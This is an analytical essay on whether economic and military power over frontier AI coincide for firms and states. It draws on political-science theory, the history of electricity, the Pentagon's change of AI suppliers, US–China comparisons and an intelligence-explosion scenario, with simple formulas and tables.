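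Overlap and rank correlation can give very different results. Two actors with commercial shares of 51 and 49 per cent and military shares of 49 and 51 per cent have an overlap of 98 per cent but a rank correlation of −1. Three actors with commercial shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent and military shares of 95, 3 and 2 per cent have a perfect rank correlation but an overlap of only 45 per cent.

Something similar may have happened when the Pentagon changed suppliers. If Google's comparable AI revenue equals OpenAI's, Anthropic has about 42 per cent of the market in August 2026 and the other two have about 26 per cent each. While Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, the overlap between these market shares and each company's share of use on the networks would have been 42 per cent. If OpenAI and Google now divide that use equally, the overlap is 51 per cent.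 It would have risen even though Anthropic, the commercial leader, lost all its military use. An analyst should therefore report who leads each domain along with the overlap.

For states, missing data are a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Among the eight developers in the revenue comparison, American companies earn about 90 per cent of the revenue and Chinese companies 10 per cent. The overlap between economic and military shares would be 100 per cent if the United States also accounted for 90 per cent of the two countries' military use of frontier AI, but 60 per cent if it accounted for half. No public evidence shows which figure is closer to the truth.

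### Can one kind of power buy the other?

Political scientists call a resource fungible if its owner can easily put it to other uses, as they can with money. Baldwin recommends assuming that power resources are not fungible until evidence shows otherwise. He notes that the owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack will struggle to turn that ability into leadership of the developing world. By this reasoning, a company's sales are weak evidence of its military importance.

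Frontier models fit Baldwin's assumption less well than most resources do. He ranks money, time and information among the more fungible resources because they help in many situations, and a general-purpose model is designed to do the same. Baldwin's caution still applies to a developer's other commercial strengths, which transfer less easily to military use. A popular app or a good relationship with accountants won't help an army find a radar station.

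The political scientist Robert Art made the best-known case that military power is fungible, meaning useful well beyond war, in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (Art, 1996). Protection can make a region safe enough for trade, and a protector can ask for economic favours in return. In 1967, for example, while the United States was considering bringing troops home from West Germany, the German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

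Art and others also suggested that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin replies that rich people can buy more things than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar is more fungible. Likewise, a state with a million chips can do more than a state with a thousand, but having more chips doesn't make any one of them better suited to military work.

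Evidence that military strength brings economic benefits is also limited. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, found little sign that it attracts private capital. Protected states did seem to transfer resources to their protector, but the evidence was stronger for periods with two superpowers than with one. The best-supported benefit was a stable and open world economy, in which military strength played only a secondary role. A reply summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme, credits military primacy with much more, including foreign investment, bargaining leverage and the dollar's role as the global reserve currency.

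Drezner's finding about periods with two superpowers could matter for AI, since two states dominate the field. An American ally might buy American models partly to please its protector. The purchase alone wouldn't prove this, because the ally might have bought them anyway for their quality.

In *The Paradox of American Power* (2002), Joseph Nye compared world politics to a chess game on three boards. The United States dominated the military board, several powers shared the economic one, and nobody controlled the third, which covered cross-border activity outside governments' control. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a ranking in one kind of power from a ranking in another. But it doesn't explain why military and economic power should stay separate when the same AI models contribute to both, and Nye himself told players to watch the connections between boards.

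### What electricity did for armies

Electricity is the closest historical comparison for a technology that serves both economic and military purposes. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, finds many uses, and depends on changes in other technologies for its full benefits. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first major electrical inventions, once factories had given each machine its own motor and changed their layout.

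Armed forces were also slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry for the engineers, equipment and know-how needed for hundreds of separate uses.

One test of this compares Britain and Russia around the First World War. The Russian military trained scientists, tested equipment and was the country's largest buyer of electrical goods, but Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills,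 so Russia's general poverty and military culture probably don't explain the whole gap in electrical equipment.

The submarine comparison is not a clean test, because Russian submarines also used electric propulsion and depended on German engines. A single case also can't establish a general rule. For AI, the timing is the most doubtful part. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But in 2026 American forces were already using a frontier model in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, and a new model can reach users without anyone rebuilding a factory. Ding and Dafoe could fairly answer that rapid use doesn't necessarily make a military more effective, and nobody has yet measured whether it did in that campaign.

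Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and reorganisation they require. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, so few navies adopted them. In a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz suggested that civilian AI might spread quickly among armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. He allowed for exceptions if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if compute became too expensive for most countries.

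The Pentagon's chatbot platform gained a million users in two months, but removing Claude from the software and routines built around it took more than seven months. An armed force's ability to reorganise is therefore probably a poor predictor of whether it uses AI for memos, but a good predictor of whether it uses AI well for targeting.

### Power over the hubs of a network

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a state can use its economic position to coerce others without using its army. When a network runs through a few hubs, a state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut off an opponent. In 2012, for instance, the payment-messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. SWP, a German research institute, observes that the United States and China, among others, are using economic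 and technological measures more often in foreign policy.

Cutting off a country's access can weaken this power over time, because it gives the country a reason to build its own supply, as China is trying to do with Huawei's chips. The power also disappears where there is no hub, as with open weights. Baldwin measures a country's dependence on an import by what it would have to give up to go without it, regardless of what it pays now. By that test, an army that runs downloaded weights on chips it already owns depends very little on American cloud companies, even if its country's businesses rent from them every day.

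### What pushes the domains together or apart

Eight influences could make the economic and military rankings more or less alike. Each of them implies something an observer could check:

| Influence | Effect | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips and models | Together | States with the most compute lead in both domains | A state with little compute matches them on hard military tasks |
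| State authority over firms | Together | Armed forces get the best commercial models on their own terms | Leading developers refuse, and the military goes without |
| Automated AI research | Together | The leader pulls away in commercial and military tests at once | Rivals keep pace, or users can't absorb the gains |
| Supplier exclusion | Apart | A firm's military rank falls while its sales rank holds | Its models still reach the armed forces by other routes |
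| Secret data | Apart | An old model with secret data beats a new one without | The newer model wins anyway |
| Integration and training | Apart | Two armies get very different results from the same model | Their results converge soon after delivery |
| Restricted release | Apart | Chosen users can do things that ordinary customers can't | Public models catch up before the head start matters |
| Open weights | Apart | Armed forces without a national developer perform near the frontier | They lack the chips and staff to use what they download |

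The evidence that shared inputs make economic and military power coincide is strongest for states, because compute is so unequally distributed between them. State authority over firms may matter less than it seems, since a government can often buy capabilities that it can't order firms to provide. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the US government can procure strategically important capabilities from companies that remain independent of it.

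A government also needs only one capable supplier. If each of four developers had a 50 per cent chance of refusing its terms, independently of the others, the chance that all four refused would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. But developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A shared objection would make it more likely that all four refuse, and a shared fear of punishment would make it more likely that all four accept. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with rivals' models, economic and military power still coincided for the United States but diverged for Anthropic.

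The formula for the correlation between economic and military capability, introduced with the figures on compute, assumed that an actor's commercial strengths (X) and military strengths (Y) vary independently. They may not. A developer with many business customers can better afford to refuse an army, so a high X may go with a low Y. The general formula, with K still standing for models and compute, is

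r = [V(K) + C(X, Y)] / √[(V(K) + V(X)) × (V(K) + V(Y))]

where C is the covariance, which is negative when high values of one factor tend to accompany low values of the other. If all three variances are 1, r is 0.5 when X and Y are independent and falls to 0.25 when C is −0.5. If a government steers its military contracts to the most successful companies, C is positive, and at 0.5 it raises r to 0.75.

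The more secret data and training matter, the more armed forces differ in military capability, which raises V(Y). If V(K) is 4, the other two variances are 1 and there is no covariance, r is 0.8. Raising V(Y) to 4 lowers r to 0.63. There is no good public test of how large V(Y) is. The most informative test would give two armed forces the same model and compare their error rates on the same past cases, first without each force's own data and then with it.

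Whether a restricted release favours economic or military power depends on who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a supplier, which at first favoured the economic domain. When developers show new models to government agencies before the public, the military domain may benefit first. With open weights, a developer's revenue is almost unrelated to the military capability its model provides, because a foreign army can use a Moonshot model heavily while Moonshot earns little from it.

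### The United States and China

Economic and military power over frontier AI probably coincide in the United States, though the evidence is much stronger for economic power. The government's control is less complete, since it hasn't shown that it can make an unwilling developer serve the armed forces.

China is second in revenue and compute, and its military rank is unknown. A ranking based on frontier models might also miss an important source of Chinese strength. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes how cheap open models spread through China's factories, logistics networks and robots. Their use produces data that developers can use to improve industrial models. American chip controls do little to interrupt this process because it depends more on factories than on the largest training runs.

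If Luong is right, China could gain military strength through production even while its best models trail. Electricity added to military strength partly in this way. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year, helped by cheap power and mass production. For AI, the argument still needs evidence that the data make factories more productive. China lets companies record data as assets on their balance sheets, but this doesn't show that robots have learned anything from the data. It would be much more convincing if output per worker rose more at factories that adopted the models than at similar factories that didn't.

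### A commercial leader without a military customer

Anthropic is the clearest case of economic and military power diverging, but the separation is incomplete. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos after the ban, and Anthropic's methods may influence rivals that do supply the Pentagon.

Foreign governments may not distinguish a private AI company's power from that of its home state. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military analysts consistently treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, although a private company built it. A rival army that reasons this way will prepare for Claude whether or not the Pentagon has it. Anthropic can therefore affect the military balance through other states' expectations even if it sells nothing to any military.

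### States without a frontier developer

Israel and Ukraine have used AI extensively in war, but neither is home to a frontier developer. Their advantage comes from trained units, battlefield data and specialised software, which are all part of Y in the formula. They are therefore strong in military AI but don't have much power over frontier AI. If they came to rely on a frontier model for targeting, they would have to choose between a foreign supplier that could withhold later versions and an open-weight model some months behind the frontier.

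The Gulf states have money, energy and data centres. Segal groups them with the EU, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an advantage in one part of the supply chain or by adopting AI faster than others. Microsoft estimates that the United Arab Emirates already has the highest rate of AI use in the world. But a data centre on a state's territory may belong to a foreign company and contain chips that arrived under a foreign licence.

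Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a measure that captures this:

AI sovereignty = compute the state controls / all compute it can use

Clancy and Naugle measure a state's sovereignty over compute as the share of the compute it can use that foreign companies do not control. If a state can use ten units and foreign companies control eight, its sovereignty is 20 per cent. They compare such a state to an air force that flies imported aircraft from borrowed airfields, which may be powerful but could be grounded if the owner of the aircraft or the airfield objects. They suggest a similar ratio for frontier models. The ratio should be reported alongside the total compute a state can use, because a country with one small data centre of its own and no access to anyone else's would score 100 per cent.

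Owning a data centre can be a military weakness. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. A Gulf state that hosts a large share of its region's compute may earn more from AI than its neighbours but also give enemies a better target.

### Suppliers with no share of use

ASML and TSMC sell no frontier models, so their share of both commercial and military use is zero, and they add nothing to the overlap between the two. Yet both uses depend on chips that nobody could make without these companies' products. The measure counts participation, so it misses their power to stop others from participating.

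Much of the power that comes from supplying a chokepoint in frontier AI belongs to governments. The Netherlands can forbid ASML to export a machine, and American rules apply to TSMC because it uses American technology. So a chokepoint supplier can delay both economic and military uses of AI without being free to decide when to do so. If a buyer replaced the supplier's product within a few months, that would be strong evidence that the chokepoint was weaker than the supplier's market share implied.

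### The completed grid

Putting these cases together with the measurements gives the following picture for December 2026:

| | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic domain** | **Firms:** Anthropic and OpenAI lead, nearly level in customer spending. **States:** the United States is first in revenue and China second. Who gains most in productivity is unknown. | **Firms:** developers of closed models and cloud owners can stop use within hours, chip suppliers only future growth. **States:** the United States has the widest reach. China can restrict future releases of its own models. |
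| **Military domain** | **Firms:** OpenAI and Anthropic lead in public cyber tests. The order in targeting and intelligence is unknown. **States:** the United States has the strongest public record. China's rank is unknown, as is the extent of frontier AI in Israeli and Ukrainian targeting. | **Firms:** developers can refuse new versions but can't recall copies on classified networks. **States:** each commands its own forces. The United States can exclude suppliers, but its power to compel them is unproven. How far China compels its leading developers is unknown. |

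The United States is the only actor with a strong claim in all four cells. No firm has a comparable claim, because the firms that lead in capability have the least control over military use once they have delivered a model. Most of the unknowns are in the military row, so new information could change the Chinese entries considerably. It is much less likely to change the American entries, which are already based on public cases.

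### Could a lead in AI research soon bring both?

Some researchers expect these differences to matter less as AI does more of the work of improving AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total humans can do.

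A hypothetical example shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing by 4 per cent annually, and AI does 1 unit, growing 25-fold annually. The total rises from 101 to 129 in the first year, which few people outside research would notice, and to about 733 in the second.

An actor that got there first could use the extra research to improve its models further, so a small lead would grow. The resulting inventions could include both profitable products and new weapons. In the extreme version of the argument, the leader gains what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that this is possible. Segal warns that if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up.

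Physical work limits how fast this could happen. If experiments and construction take a share s of a project's time and AI speeds up only the rest, by a factor of a, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/a]

If 30 per cent of a project's time goes to work that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development or particle physics. Among military uses, a research lead would therefore probably help cyber operations first, and missiles and aircraft later, because a computer can write and test an exploit without building anything.

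For a research lead to become economic or military power, customers and armed forces also have to adopt the new models. A software company can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while an army may need a year or more to certify one for an existing system. A sudden research lead could therefore raise economic power first, and the two kinds of power would diverge for a while. AI may shorten certification too, but soldiers would still need training, and people would still have to decide who is responsible for a strike.

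Imitation is a weaker safeguard than a stable lag suggests. If a follower stays L months behind and the leader's models improve at a times the old pace, the gap in capability, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is

gap = a × L

If the pace of AI progress doubled, a follower that stayed about 6.5 months behind, as it is today, would be missing about 13 months of progress at the old pace. Followers learn partly from the outputs of released models, so the leader could slow them down by keeping its best model private, but it would give up sales. The leader may therefore have to choose between economic and military power, because earning the most revenue requires releasing the model, while seeking the largest military advantage is a reason to keep it private.

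Nuclear weapons set a further limit, because a state can deter a more advanced rival as long as it can still do unacceptable damage in return, even without good AI models. Patell and Guest explain that the leader would have a decisive advantage only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions. A rival that feared the leader was about to meet them might attack first, and large data centres are hard to hide.

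A research lead is more likely to bring both economic and military power to a state than to a firm. The laboratory that makes the breakthrough has no army, and its government can forbid it to sell the results. The government could buy the new capability for military use while the country's other companies used it commercially. Signs that a lead was bringing both kinds of power would include a growing gap on tests that developers can't prepare for and much shorter delays before businesses and armed forces benefit from new models. Better test scores alone would be evidence of a research lead, but not of economic or military power.
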